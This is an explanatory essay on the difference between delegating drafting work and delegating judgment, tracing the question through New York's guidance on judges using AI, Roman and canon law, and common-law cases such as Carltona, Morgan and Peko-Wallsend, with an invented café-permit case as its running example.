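# Delegating the work and delegating the judgment, in law and in AI-assisted work

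## What does it mean to delegate the work but keep the judgment?

People with the power to decide something rarely do all the work that leads up to the decision. Judges have law clerks, ministers have civil servants, senior lawyers have junior ones, and all of them now have AI systems that can produce a plausible draft in seconds. Law and professional ethics have long allowed this help. They also hold that certain decisions belong to a particular person, who may let others prepare the papers but must make up their own mind. That person might delegate the making of an artefact (a draft, summary, search result, score or report), or might also delegate the judgment, which means deciding whether the artefact is right and what to do based on it. The decision-maker is whoever the law, a contract or a professional rule holds answerable for the judgment.

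In an invented case, a café owner asks the town council for a permit to put tables on the pavement. A bylaw lets the licensing officer refuse if the tables would unreasonably obstruct people walking past, and the council's guidance suggests leaving two metres clear. An assistant, who could be a junior colleague or an AI system, reads the file and drafts a refusal letter with two reasons: the tables would leave only 1.8 metres, and neighbours complained twice last summer about a blocked pavement. The officer signs it.

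The file also shows that one of the complaints was about the bar next door, and that the guidance lets the officer accept less than two metres on a quiet street like this one. Nobody can tell from the signed letter whether she knew either of these things, or whether she would still have refused if she had.

### From the application to the signature

Six steps lead to the refusal: gathering the facts, selecting the ones that matter, researching the rule, drafting, deciding and signing. Some are much safer for the officer to delegate than others.

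New York's advisory committee on judicial ethics calls tasks like measuring the pavement "ministerial" and says a judge may delegate them, while "judicial" functions must stay with the judge. The New York State Unified Court System's *Opinion 18-04(B)* (2018) collects the committee's paired examples. Staff may count the cash that a defendant posts for bail, but only the judge may determine whether a bond gives enough assurance that the defendant will return to court. Staff may look up whether a litigant's address lies inside a geographic boundary, but may not determine whether the court can reject the papers for lack of jurisdiction. In each pair, the task that staff may do has an answer that any careful person would reach.

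Selecting what matters looks just as clerical, but it often takes judgment. By reporting "two complaints" and leaving out the bar, the assistant has already pushed the case towards refusal. In *Using AI for Legal Tasks* (2026), Artigliere, a retired Florida judge, argues that lawyers and judges exercise judgment throughout the work, in choosing the task, picking the materials and framing the prompt, and that someone who only looks over a finished answer has become a reviewer of the machine's conclusions. He uses AI himself, as a note on the essay discloses. If he is right, the judgment can't be confined to a single step. The officer still doesn't have to read every paper in the file, but she does need some way to find out what the selection left out. Here, opening the two complaints would have been enough.

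Research carries a similar risk. Anyone can find the two-metre figure, but if the assistant misses the exception for quiet streets, the officer is left doing a subtraction instead of making the choice the bylaw gives them.

Signing is one of the easiest steps to delegate, though it might seem the most personal. In *Whether the President May Sign a Bill* (2005), the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the President can sign a bill by telling a subordinate to affix his signature, for instance with an autopen. The Office relied on old common law, including a 1701 English ruling that a man could authorise someone else to endorse his name on a bill of exchange, with the same effect as if he had done it himself. It stressed that it was not suggesting the President could delegate the decision to approve the bill. New York's ethics committee had earlier told judges to sign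 every discretionary document in person. In its 2018 opinion, it thought this could be too strict and allowed a clerk to apply a signature stamp if the law permits it, the judge consents, and the judge "personally made the decision".

### Who drafts and who judges

Drafting and deciding remain, and they can fall to the same person or to different people.

| Who drafts the letter | Who judges the application | In the café case |
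|---|---|---|
| The officer | The officer | She reads the file, decides to refuse and writes the letter. |
| The assistant | The officer | She checks the complaints, considers the quiet-street exception, and then signs the draft or sends it back. |
| The officer | Someone else | She asks a manager or a chatbot whether to refuse, and writes up the answer in her own words. |
| The assistant | The assistant | She signs without looking into it. |

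The officer who signs without looking is rubber-stamping, that is, adopting an artefact without examining it enough to be able to reject it. Most worries about AI drafts concern her. The officer who writes up somebody else's answer gets less attention, though she has given away just as much. Every word of the letter is hers, the measurements may be perfect, and a comparison of her text with the chatbot's would find no copying. Still, someone else settled the application. A test that looks only at who wrote the text will clear her and may wrongly condemn the officer who adopted a good draft after careful thought. (Courts meet this problem when a judge copies a party's text into a decision.)

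A Maine licensing dispute, *Baffer v. Department of Human Services*, came close to her situation. A department hearing officer wrote the decision upholding the denial of a licence. Department policy had him make his own findings of fact, but he concluded that on matters of discretion he had to defer to the staff whose refusal he was reviewing. He said so openly, so he misled nobody, but on the discretionary point his decision contained the staff's judgment.

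Delegating a judgment is worse when it is concealed. Frank Roncarelli, a Montreal restaurant owner, lost his liquor licence in 1946. According to the Canadian Encyclopedia's *Roncarelli v Duplessis*, he had lawfully provided bail for many Jehovah's Witnesses, and the authorities found him troublesome. The chairman of the Quebec Liquor Commission had broad statutory power to issue or cancel licences. According to *Witnessing Arbitrariness*, an article on the case, the chairman formally refused the licence, but the premier, Maurice Duplessis, in effect made the decision, and the real grounds came out through Duplessis's remarks to the press and both men's testimony. Lawyers would call the chairman's part abdication, because he left to someone else a judgment he was bound to make, while appearing to have made it himself.

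### The New York formula

Williams (2026) writes in *From Process to Evidence*, a study of New York's rules on legal AI, that a judge "may delegate drafting, but not judgment, to AI". The line is Williams's own summary of advice from the New York courts' advisory committee on AI, and it is a good one. In Appendix 9 of the New York State Unified Court System's *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025), the committee itself writes that judicial authority and decision-making "must not be 'delegated' to AI". Judges may use approved tools for help with drafting or editing, and they remain solely responsible for what their decisions contain.

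The original is also more cautious about drafting than the formula is. It warns that AI help must not obscure or usurp the judge's authorship, and the body of the report asks judges to keep "authorship and control" over everything they produce. The courts' interim AI policy, which the same committee drafted, calls general-purpose AI programs unsuitable for legal writing. The first list of approved tools nevertheless included two such programs, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat. The policy explains that approval means a product is technologically safe, not necessarily that it suits a given task. A New York judge who took the formula as blanket permission to have a chatbot write opinions would be misreading the committee. The committee offers the report as considerations and recommendations, and deliberately stops short of formal guidelines.

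Other American writers on the courts agree that judges should decide cases themselves, but differ on whether they should use AI for drafting. Colorado Lawyer's *The Legal Technology Advisory Committee* (2026) holds that judges should never use AI to decide cases but can benefit greatly from secure and reliable tools. Marchant (2024), in *AI Judges and Legal Ethics*, went further and advised judges against using AI even to draft final opinions or orders. He based this on the limits of AI at the time, so better tools could change his answer on drafting without changing the principle that the judge decides the case.

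### What counts as having judged

The formula tells a judge what to keep and leaves open what keeping it involves. A workable definition has three elements. A decision-maker has judged a matter if they

- know the material points,
- are able to reject the draft, and
- hold reasons for the result that they could defend.

A point is material if changing it might change the result. The width of the pavement and the exception for quiet streets are material; the colour of the tables isn't. Reading the draft will not always show a reviewer which points are material. Williams separates errors of commission, which are on the page for a reviewer to check (an invented citation, a misquoted source), from errors of omission, where something is missing. Nothing in the refusal letter points to the exception it leaves out. Williams says the only way to find an omission is to redo the work. That seems too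 strong for the café case, since an officer who already knows the guidance would spot the gap at once, but it is about right for an officer new to the job.

An officer can reject a draft only if she has the understanding, time and authority to do so. If she has four hundred letters to sign by noon, she lacks the time. If her manager has ordered her to follow the system's recommendation, she lacks the authority, however well she knows the file. An officer who has all three keeps the judgment even if the assistant is good and she agrees with every draft for a month, because she could have rejected any of them.

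The officer may take her reasons from the draft, provided she understands and accepts them. If asked, she should be able to tell the café owner why she didn't simply approve fewer tables, and not just say "that's what the letter says".

Each of these elements is contested in law. Courts, legislatures and professional bodies give different answers on whether a summary of the file gives enough knowledge of it, whether a power to reject counts if nobody has ever used it, and whether the decision-maker must have had the reasons in mind when signing or reasons worked out afterwards are enough. Their answers differ partly because they ask these questions for different purposes.

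### Permission, responsibility and validity

Arguments about delegation often treat three questions as one: whether the decision-maker was allowed to delegate, who is responsible for errors, and whether the resulting act is valid. Answering one of these doesn't answer the other two, or establish whether the decision-maker exercised judgment.

Suppose the council forbids staff to put applicants' files into an AI system, and the officer does it anyway, then checks everything and makes up her own mind. She has broken a rule and may face discipline, but she has still judged the application. Her refusal may stand, depending on how the law treats decisions made through such a breach. Now suppose the council allows every kind of help, and a surveyor misreads the tape. The officer may well have to answer for a mistake she had no reason to suspect. A signature often works this way. Williams observes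 that a lawyer who certifies a court filing accepts responsibility for it, but this doesn't show that she relied on the tool appropriately.

The opinions on signatures treat validity and permission as separate questions. The Office of Legal Counsel addressed validity, since it had to say whether a bill signed by autopen becomes law. New York's ethics committee addressed only ethical permission. It told the judge to work out separately whether the governing law allowed a stamp, a legal question it could not answer.

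In *Scott v. N.D. Workers Compensation Bureau*, a North Dakota case, an agency's outside lawyer advised a director to reject the decision that an administrative law judge had recommended. The lawyer then drafted the findings and the order denying benefits, and the director signed. The court found that this arrangement broke a statute against private contact between a decision-maker and people who took part in the hearing or had an interest in the case. That fault is separate from rubber-stamping, which the arrangement also resembles, because a director who weighed the lawyer's advice for a week before signing would have broken the same statute. In Roncarelli's case, the statute had given the licensing power to the chairman, but in 1959 the Supreme Court of Canada ordered the premier to pay the damages personally.

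### Why accuracy doesn't settle it

The number of correct letters doesn't show whether an officer exercised judgment. Suppose an AI system prepares 100 permit letters and gets 95 of them right. One officer signs them all unread, and 95 applicants receive the correct answer. A second officer examines every letter and corrects three of the five bad ones, but she also changes four correct answers to wrong ones, so 94 applicants receive the correct answer, one fewer than for the officer who read nothing.

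Two other measures distinguish the officers. One is how often a reviewer accepts correct output, and the other is how often she catches incorrect output. Together they measure what Williams, borrowing from research on how people work with machines, calls appropriate reliance, which means accepting output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The first officer accepts all of the correct letters but catches none of the bad ones, while the second accepts about 96 per cent of the correct letters and catches 60 per cent of the bad ones. Both measures require many cases and an independent way of knowing the right answers, so they are of little use for judging any single letter. The approval rate is not a substitute because, as Williams notes, a high rate may come from a reliable tool or from a lenient reviewer.

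Error is no better as a test, because people who judge for themselves often get things wrong. When an appeal court reverses a trial judge, it doesn't usually suppose that somebody else made the decision. But the more easily a person who had examined the matter would have caught a mistake, the more the mistake suggests that nobody examined it. If the letter refuses a permit for a different street, probably nobody read it. If it treats the two-metre guidance as a fixed rule, the officer may have read every page and misunderstood the law.

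## What do the Latin terms mean, and what does civil law say?

Two Latin phrases can serve as names for the two things the licensing officer might hand over. *Delegatio operationis* means delegating the operation, or the work, and *abdicatio iudicii* means giving up the judgment. Both appear to be modern labels rather than Roman legal maxims, since exact-phrase searches of the web, research preprints and the news find no source that uses either one. A manuscript that isn't online may contain them, but a settled doctrine would also appear in online sources. The maxim *delegatus non potest delegare* (a delegate may not delegate) does, and Mondaq's *Delegatus Non Potest Delegare* describes it as a working presumption of Canadian administrative law.

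So nobody should cite the two phrases as ancient authority, but their words have a long history in civil law, the legal tradition that grew out of Roman law and now covers most of continental Europe, Latin America and Quebec. That history includes rules for problems quite close to the officer's, though usually under other names.

### Delegation as a way out of a debt

In Roman private law, *delegatio* concerned debts. Suppose a café owner owes her baker 500 euros, and a catering client owes her the same sum. She has the client promise the money to the baker instead. If the baker accepts, she no longer owes him anything. The Catholic Encyclopedia's 1908 article *Delegation* defines the Roman institution as the substitution of one debtor for another, with the second paying in the name of the first. The Digest, a collection of jurists' writings that the emperor Justinian issued in the sixth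 century, treats delegation together with novation, the replacement of an old obligation by a new one. Scott's *The Civil Law* translates the heading as "Concerning novations and delegations". Spain's Civil Code still handles a change of debtor through novation, which one article treats as a way of ending an obligation and later articles treat more as a way of modifying it.

With this meaning, *delegatio operationis* would describe an officer who no longer has a duty to produce the letter because the assistant has taken over that duty. That is nearly the opposite of what people now mean by delegating the work. New York's judges, for example, may get help with a draft but remain solely responsible for what it contains.

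The word fits better in the law of public power. In canon law, the law of the Catholic Church, delegation means commissioning someone to exercise jurisdiction in the name of the person delegating it. But jurisdiction includes the power to decide, so a canon lawyer might well use "delegation" for what *abdicatio* means in the Latin pair.

### Giving up a judgment openly

*Abdicatio* meant resigning, for instance from a public office or a guardianship. A Roman magistrate who abdicated visibly stopped being a magistrate. The word only partly fits the officer who signs letters unread, because she gives up the judgment while keeping her post and pretending to exercise it.

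*Iudicium* is ambiguous too, since it can mean either a whole trial or the judgment at the end of it. Justinian used the phrase *absolutio ab observatione iudicii* for cases that a court stopped pursuing after one party fled, and there the word plainly means the proceedings. A definition in later Church Latin covers both senses: *iudicium* is the lawful argument and settling of a case between a claimant and a defendant, carried out by a judge. Someone who met *abdicatio iudicii* without context might reasonably think it meant that a litigant had dropped a lawsuit.

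A Roman judge who was puzzled by a case could swear *sibi non liquere*, that the matter was not clear to him. Zabłocki (1996), in *Iudex qui iuravit sibi non liquere*, writes about Aulus Gellius, a Roman author whom the praetors (the magistrates in charge of the courts) picked to serve as a judge. Roman judges of his time didn't have to know any law; a citizen of sufficient social standing could be on the list of judges. Gellius looked for Greek and Latin books on a judge's duties, but they didn't help him with a dispute over a sum of money that puzzled him.

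Gellius had looked for help with the work and still could not form a judgment. The oath let a judge admit this instead of giving someone else's answer as his own.

Modern judges mostly lack this option. They must allow the claim or reject it, and the French Civil Code of 1804 forbids them to refuse a case on the pretext that the law is silent or obscure. A criminal court may acquit for lack of evidence, but an acquittal is also a decision. A judge who can't make up her mind must still produce a result, and a confident draft from someone else will then be hard to resist. The duty to decide therefore can't ensure that the judge reaches the decision herself.

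### What a craftsman promises

Roman rules on craftsmen come closer to the *operatio* of the first phrase. The jurist Ulpian held that a craftsman who breaks a customer's gem while setting or engraving it is liable if he lacked skill, but not if the stone was flawed, unless he had agreed to bear that risk. Another jurist, Paul, considered a builder who puts up a block of flats entirely at his own expense. Although the builder transfers ownership of the materials to the customer, as in a sale, Paul classed the deal as a contract of hire, because the craftsman hires out his labour, "that is, the obligation of making" the thing.

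Paul was classifying contracts, not deciding who may do the building, but his explanation suggests how someone can owe a piece of work without doing all of it personally. The builder must see that the flats get built, but nobody expects him to mix all the mortar himself.

Whether an engraver must do the work himself depends on what he and the customer agreed, even when the physical task is the same. A customer who wants her initials on a ring probably doesn't care who in the workshop cuts them. But if she chose this engraver for his style, she has bought personal performance, which means he must do the engraving himself, and someone else's equally good work does not fulfil that duty.

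For the same reason, the customer can usually release the engraver from doing the work himself, and she may be happy to if his apprentice turns out to be better. The café owner can't release the licensing officer in this way, because she didn't choose the officer and the bylaw gave the decision to whoever holds the post. Even if the café owner would accept the assistant's view, the officer may still owe her own judgment to the council and to the people who walk down the street. Contract law therefore explains how a duty can be personal, but it's less help in working out who may waive a duty that comes with a public office.

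### Roman judges who passed on their cases

In public office, by a custom that Roman jurists traced to their ancestors, only a person who held jurisdiction in his own right, not by delegation, could pass it on. The emperor Gordian applied the same idea to judges in AD 239. In Scott's (1932) translation, *The Enactments of Justinian. The Code. Book III*, a judge delegated by another judge may not appoint a third, because he himself performs judicial functions. The exception is a judge whom the emperor appointed.

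Gordian's rule covers the whole job of judging. It doesn't address clerks or separate the work from the decision. But Gordian did tie the ban to the delegated judge's task. The judge was given the case to judge it, and finding another judge would leave that task undone.

Constantine came nearer to the modern question in a ruling of 316. It required judges to examine a case thoroughly and then ask both parties repeatedly whether they wished to add anything. Judges had to do this whether they would decide the case themselves or refer it to someone higher. In a referral, the lower judge prepared a case for someone else to decide, and Constantine evidently regarded that preparation as more than clerical work.

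Justinian added a reason of conscience for judges to decide cases themselves. In 530 he ordered that the Scriptures lie before the court from the opening of a case until the judge announced the decision, so that judges would remember that God was judging them too. He presented this as reviving an older practice, which required judges to swear before taking office that they would decide according to truth and law. Such an oath binds only the person who swears it, so if a judge let somebody else decide, the parties would be relying on someone who had not sworn it.

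Emperors sometimes let officials delegate decisions when the stakes were low. In the *Letter of Julian on Judges*, the emperor Julian allowed provincial governors to appoint "petty judges" for unimportant cases. He reasoned that governors would have less to do, yet would "so to speak, themselves" perform the duty when the people they had chosen performed it. The letter survives in the legal collections and, in a longer form, on two inscriptions from Aegean islands.

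The words "so to speak" matter because the governor hadn't heard the case and perhaps didn't know it existed; Julian counted the petty judge's work as the governor's own. A council could similarly let an assistant decide easy café permits in the officer's name. That might be sensible, but it would delegate the judgment, and the officer could not afterwards claim to have weighed each application. Julian limited his permission to minor cases, so a governor could not have used it to avoid a serious case that he found tedious.

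### The canon that separates preparing from deciding

The closest historical match for the distinction is canon 135 §3 of the 1983 Code of Canon Law, which applies to the Latin, or western, Catholic Church. Under this canon, judges and panels of judges must exercise their judicial power as the law prescribes and cannot delegate it, except for acts preparatory to a decree or sentence. A sentence is the court's decision on the case, and decrees are its other rulings. In the café case, this rule would let a judge send someone to take measurements, but he would have to decide about the tables himself.

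Canon law was not always so strict. *La delegación de la potestad judicial por parte del obispo diocesano* (Roca, 2025) traces the history of the rule. In the Middle Ages, a principal judge could delegate the hearing of a case to another cleric, and surviving thirteenth-century form letters suggest that a general claim of urgent business was a sufficient reason. The Code of 1917 also allowed the decision to be delegated. The stricter rule came with a reform programme that a synod of bishops approved in 1967. The programme aimed to separate the functions of Church government and to avoid even the suspicion of arbitrary rule. The code of the Eastern Catholic Churches contains a matching canon and expressly makes a forbidden delegation void.

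Almost all canon lawyers accept that a judge may delegate the *instrucción*, the stage of gathering evidence and preparing the trial. Roca explains that the person in charge looks for the facts and doesn't determine anyone's rights, so strictly speaking he isn't judging. Vatican guidance on abuse cases draws a similar line for the inquiry before that stage. The investigator collects useful information and asks whether the accusation is plausible, without trying to reach moral certainty, the degree of conviction a Church judge needs to convict.

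The line is less clear in practice. An instructor may have the power to settle side issues by decree. The authorities can also impose precautionary measures that suspend some of the accused's rights before any trial, which affects the accused much as a decision would. Even Llobell, a canonist who favours a broad power to delegate, calls the instructor's power an incidental power to decide and thinks it too important for people without legal training.

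Roca's sharpest argument is that selecting the relevant facts is indirectly a decision to the extent that it influences the outcome. The assistant on the café file made this kind of selection when he wrote "two complaints" and left out the bar next door. Under canon 135 his work would count as preparatory, but he had already narrowed what the officer could see by the time the file reached her. Roca would apply safeguards earlier, by having the law determine in advance who will act as instructor and require that person to be impartial. That seems better than relying on the judge to notice what's missing.

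### The bishop's extraordinary court

In March 2021, after an alleged crime under Church law, a bishop set up an "extraordinary" court to try the one person accused. The defence argued that canon 135 §3 ruled this out and that the court's sentence was therefore null. On 17 October 2023 the Roman Rota, one of the Church's highest courts, held that a diocesan bishop may delegate judicial power, including the power to decide.

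Canon 135 allows delegation only for preparatory acts, so it seems to forbid a bishop from handing over an entire trial, which would undermine the match. The best argument that he can hand one over comes from the rest of the Code. A canon on counterclaims refers to a judge delegated for a single case. Under another, once the defendant has received a lawful summons, a delegated judge keeps his jurisdiction even if the person who delegated it loses his own. Llobell argues that these rules are mainly for diocesan courts and would make little sense if bishops couldn't appoint such judges. Del Pozzo, another canonist, reaches the same conclusion from the wording of canon 135. It refers to judges and panels, so he reads it as binding those who judge on the bishop's behalf and leaving the bishop himself free to delegate.

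The Rota also relied on the principle that laws restricting the exercise of rights should be read narrowly. Roca rejects this, arguing that a bishop's jurisdiction is a public competence that belongs to the office, so limiting it takes away nobody's personal right.

Arrieta argues that no bishop can delegate the power to decide, because it is indivisible. This is a bad argument, since, as Roca points out, the Pope's judicial power is of the same kind and everyone agrees that he can delegate it. A better argument against the bishop's power is that the 1917 Code expressly allowed such delegation and the 1983 Code dropped the provision, presumably on purpose. Roca gives this argument the same weight as the one from the other canons, and accepts that current law permits the Rota's answer.

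She still thinks bishops should not have this power in a case like the one before the Rota, because the accused has a right to a fair trial. In her view, nobody should face a judge whom the authorities chose for that one person after the facts were known. She would not object if a bishop delegated a whole class of cases in advance, such as every annulment in his diocese that involves a foreigner who married to obtain nationality. She therefore disagrees with the Rota mostly about when and for whom the bishop picks the judge, and only a little about whether he must judge the case himself.

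After this ruling, the match is narrower than the text of the canon suggests. An ordinary Church judge still cannot delegate the decision, but a bishop can because the power is his own. This closely resembles the Roman custom about jurisdiction that someone holds in his own right. *Representation and Ostensible Authority in Medieval Learned Law* (Rossi, 2019) is a reason to be careful about tracing a line from the Roman custom to the canon and on to the advice that New York now gives its judges. "Purified of their history, parallels are easy to make", Rossi warns. He studies a Roman text about a runaway slave who got himself elected praetor, and the centuries of argument over whether the slave's official acts were valid. He finds that the modern doctrine on people who act in an office without a valid title owes a good deal to later writers who had misunderstood the medieval ones. Canon 135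 and the New York advice have a similar structure, but nothing suggests that one led to the other, and the reformers of the 1960s were worried about arbitrary government rather than about who drafts.

The bishop also delegated openly. The accused knew who would try him and could challenge the appointment all the way to Rome. It would have been abdication if, for example, the bishop had signed a sentence his staff had reached and let everyone think he had reached it himself.

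In the Church's shorter procedure for declaring a marriage null, a bishop can't hand over the decision, even openly. The Rota's 2016 guide reserves the sentence to the diocesan bishop and rules out delegation. Another judge's decision can't replace his, even if it is equally good, just as another engraver's work wouldn't satisfy the customer who chose one particular engraver.

### Helpers and substitutes

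All these rules depend on distinguishing a helper, who contributes to what the responsible person does, from a substitute, who does it in that person's place. For example, in the older canon law that the Catholic Encyclopedia describes, someone assigned to carry out marriage dispensations (permissions to marry despite an obstacle in Church law) could not pass that task on. He could employ others to assist him, provided their work was "only supplementary, not principal".

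A delegate of the Pope could normally sub-delegate, unless the Pope had entrusted the matter to him personally, it was unusually important, or it was "of a merely executive nature". The canonists therefore kept some tasks personal even though they involved little judgment, whereas New York's ethics committee lets judges delegate ministerial tasks because they involve little judgment. A duty can be personal for reasons unrelated to discretion, so the fact that a task is mechanical doesn't always mean someone else may do it.

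"Principal" work is harder to define. Suppose the assistant spends six hours measuring the pavement, reading the file and drafting the letter, and the officer then spends ten minutes considering whether the street is quiet enough for an exception. The assistant has done 97 per cent of the work by time, but the officer has dealt with the question on which the permit depends. If she instead spent two hours rewriting every sentence of the letter without opening the complaints, she would have done most of the visible work, but the assistant would have made the judgment.

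A rule that human work must prevail over the machine's would have the same problem. Hours and word counts are easy to record, but they measure the artefact. The better measure is who settled the points that could have changed the result, but it is much harder to apply. This is because, as Roca's argument about facts shows, the person who picks the material may settle some of those points before anyone else knows they exist.

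Appeals are a more practical test. In the older canon law, a party could appeal from a delegate to the person who had delegated him. A party could not appeal from a vicar-general, the bishop's general deputy, to the bishop, because the two counted as one court. If a delegate passed all his authority in a matter to a sub-delegate, an appeal from the sub-delegate went to the superior who had first given the commission, because the delegate no longer had any part in the case.

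This treats a substitute's decision as the substitute's own, whereas a helper makes no decision that anyone could appeal. A hidden substitution therefore does the most harm to a person who wants to challenge the result. If the café owner asks the officer to reconsider, she will expect a second look, although the officer has not yet looked at the case at all.

The same encyclopedia may contain the nearest thing to a historical basis for *abdicatio* in the modern pair. Bishops and others below the Pope could delegate much of their authority, but they could not delegate all of it permanently without his permission, because that would be "equivalent to abdication". Whether delegation becomes abdication here depends on how much is handed over and for how long. An officer who lets the assistant decide one permit while she is ill has a substitute for a day. If she never takes the decisions back,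 she has in effect left her post. But the canonists were thinking of an open transfer that the Pope could approve, while the officer who signs everything unread hasn't asked anyone for permission.

### What Spanish judges now call it

Judges in civil-law countries are using this vocabulary for AI, but not as the Latin pair would suggest. Spain's General Council of the Judiciary, which governs the country's judges, has issued Instruction 2/2026 on AI. Montalbán Losada, Piñeiro Vilas and Serrano (2026) discuss what it means for working judges in *Boletín Inteligencia Artificial*, a bulletin from the Madrid section of a judges' association. Montalbán Losada, writing from his own experience as a judge, accepts AI as a support in preparing decisions. According to the bulletin's introduction, the danger he describes is that assistance turns unnoticed into a *delegación del juicio jurisdiccional*,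 a delegation of the judicial judgment. The Spanish phrase uses "delegation" for what is forbidden, while the Latin pair uses it for what is permitted.

Either usage works as long as people say what is being handed over. With the Spanish one, readers won't assume that "delegation" is harmless. It also describes a gradual handover better than *abdicatio* does, since a magistrate knows when he is resigning, but a judge who relies a little more on drafts each month may not realize he is giving up his judgment.

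Piñeiro Vilas, in the same bulletin, proposes widening the idea of judicial independence. Judges have traditionally needed protection from pressure by governments and litigants. She would add "cognitive independence", the effective ability to form a view of one's own. By that standard, a judge under no outside pressure would still not be fully independent if she can no longer work out what she thinks without first seeing the draft.

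## How much may a public official leave to staff?

Statutes give government ministers far more decisions than one person could make, so ministers often can't read the papers in a case before deciding it, as judges usually can. Courts in the common-law countries, whose law grew out of the decisions of English judges, have therefore had to work out how much of the reading, sorting and deciding an official may leave to staff.

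The starting point is the rule against sub-delegation, which presumes that someone with a discretionary power may not pass it on. Marco Falco, a litigator at the law firm Torkin Manes, explains in *Delegatus Non Potest Delegare* that in Canada the rule covers only acts that involve a significant degree of discretion or independent judgment. An official may hand over purely administrative tasks even if nothing in the statute allows it. The licensing officer could send anybody to measure the pavement, but she couldn't let them decide whether the tables obstruct it "unreasonably".

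A statute can displace the presumption, either expressly or by implication. Canadian courts will still ask whether the sub-delegation was "proper", which means that standards, rules and conditions must guide the person who receives the power. If the bylaw let the officer sub-delegate, she could tell her assistant to approve every application that leaves two metres clear and to send her the rest. She probably couldn't tell him to do whatever he thought best. By setting the criteria, she makes part of the judgment herself, in advance and for a whole class of cases. If they leave the assistant nothing to weigh, his task becomes administrative and the rule no longer applies to it. (A Quebec court recently used the rule against an arbitrator who had AI draft his reasons.)

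### The minister who never sees the file

British courts dealt with the minister's workload differently. In *Carltona* (1943), a case under wartime defence regulations, Lord Greene held that a department's responsible officials normally exercise the minister's powers under the minister's authority. A civil servant's decision therefore counts in law as the minister's own, even if the minister has never heard of the matter, so no power has been sub-delegated.

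Lord Greene also reasoned, in the passage that *Ministers May Act through Civil Servants* reproduces, that Parliament had given the discretion to the executive, so a court could check only that the decision fell within the power and that the executive had acted in good faith. The usual defence of this arrangement is that the minister answers to Parliament for whatever the department does.

*Carltona* settles who is responsible and whether the decision is valid. It doesn't mean that the minister exercised any judgment, just as Julian's rule on petty judges didn't mean that a governor had. But the civil servant did exercise judgment, because they knew the decision was theirs to make. In the café case, it's possible that nobody really considers the permit, because the assistant drafts quickly, expecting the officer to check, and she signs quickly, assuming he was careful.

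### "The one who decides must hear"

In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to treat a department as a single decision-maker. The case concerned an order by the Secretary of Agriculture that capped what agents could charge for selling cattle at the Kansas City stockyards. The statute required a "full hearing" before such an order. An examiner took the testimony, and the Assistant Secretary, serving as Acting Secretary, heard the oral argument. The Secretary then signed the findings and the order, claiming "careful consideration of the entire record".

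The agents brought fifty suits against the order. They alleged that the Secretary had neither heard nor read any of the evidence, had not considered their arguments, and knew only what his employees had told him in private. The district court struck out these allegations. The Supreme Court restored them and told the Government to answer them. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear," so if the allegations were true, there had been no full hearing.

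Hughes allowed an examiner to take the testimony without the Secretary present, competent subordinates to sift and analyse it, and the parties to argue in writing. But the officer who made the findings had to "consider and appraise the evidence which justifies them". This seems to require more than accepting a colleague's conclusion, but not reading the whole transcript. Hughes didn't say how much of the original evidence the Secretary had to see if his subordinates had analysed it well.

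The Government argued that Congress had given the power to the department, so one official could examine the evidence and another make the findings. Hughes replied that an official who had not heard the evidence could then overrule, for reasons of policy, the factual conclusions of the official who had. Courts also treated the Secretary's findings of fact as conclusive if he stayed within his authority. They could justify this deference only by assuming that whoever made the findings had studied the evidence and reached them conscientiously.

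*Morgan* restricts delegation less than its famous sentence suggests. Hughes said that if the Assistant Secretary had heard the argument, found the facts and made the order himself, the only question would have been whether the Secretary could lawfully delegate the matter. The Court left that question open. Instead, the Assistant Secretary heard the argument, and the Secretary alone took responsibility for the order, allegedly without having heard any argument.

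*Morgan* does not flatly contradict *Carltona*, because Hughes tied the duty to proceedings that resemble a trial, where the decision must rest on evidence, and distinguished them from ordinary executive action. He declined to discuss an English precedent because it concerned a different kind of administrative decision. A café permit that an officer decides from the paperwork, without a hearing, may well fall under *Carltona*.

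### Why nobody may question the Secretary

An official's duty to consider the evidence can be enforced only if someone can show that he didn't. In 1936 the Government wanted courts to presume that officials do their duty. It warned that administration would be paralysed if any losing party could make officials testify simply by alleging that they had signed without enough thought. The Court replied that it couldn't treat the Secretary's own account of his procedure as conclusive, since he could then escape the statute's conditions "by mere assertion".

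The case returned to the U.S. Supreme Court two years later as *Morgan v. United States* (1938), after the Secretary had given evidence. By the Court's account, he had sampled the testimony to get its drift and conferred with his subordinates. The Court declared the order void, but mainly because the agents had had no fair chance to learn the Government's claims against them and reply. Counsel had also argued that subordinates should present competing inferences fairly to the Secretary without choosing between them. Although this was not part of the ruling, it describes well what a good summary would do.

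By 1941 the dispute had reached the U.S. Supreme Court for the fourth time. More than half a million dollars in disputed fees had built up, and the Secretary had set rates for 1933 to 1937 so that the district court could distribute the money. That court let the agents take his deposition (sworn testimony outside the courtroom) and question him again at the trial. They asked how he had reached his conclusions, how far he had studied the record and how he had consulted his subordinates. *United States v. Morgan* (1941) held that the district court should not have allowed any of this. The Court reasoned that courts and agencies should respect each other's independence.

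The 1941 ruling blocked almost all the questions that the 1936 complaint had raised. The Secretary still had to consider the evidence, but challengers lost the most direct way to prove that he hadn't. They can still use evidence other than the official's own account of his thinking, such as who attended the hearing, when the file arrived, and whether the findings match the testimony. Deferring to others is easy to prove when the official admits it, as the Maine hearing officer did in *Baffer*, but an official who says nothing may be safe.

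There are good reasons for the bar on questioning officials. An official who signs hundreds of orders a year will remember few of them, and officials who expect questioning may spend their time preparing to look thorough. But the bar also protects careless officials, and a court that can't question them often can't tell them from careful ones.

### What the briefing leaves out

Australian courts have looked more closely at the papers that staff give to ministers. The High Court's leading case on briefings, *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs and another v Peko-Wallsend Limited and others* (1986), began with a decision to grant land to Aboriginal claimants. A case note from the same year, *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend Ltd* (1986), describes two such claims to a region near the East Alligator River. Peko-Wallsend, a mining company, had sent the government further representations,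 but the department's briefing left out a material fact. All five judges found that the Minister had failed to consider the representations.

Chief Justice Gibbs accepted that a minister can't be expected to read all the relevant papers and may reasonably rely on a summary. But the summary must bring to his attention every material fact that he must consider, unless it is insignificant. He doesn't have to consider every useful fact. A court will find an error only if he ignored something he had to consider, which it determines from the statute, including its subject matter, scope and purpose.

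The Minister could not have found the omission by reading the briefing more carefully, but the judges still set his decision aside, so the company did not suffer for his staff's omission. Under *Carltona* a civil servant's decision counts as the minister's, and under *Peko-Wallsend* a civil servant's omission can count against the minister in much the same way. If a court applied this rule to the café permit, the officer could not defend her refusal by saying that nobody had told her about the exception for quiet streets. The café owner would still have to show that the bylaw required the officer to consider the exception.

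### Reading the representations

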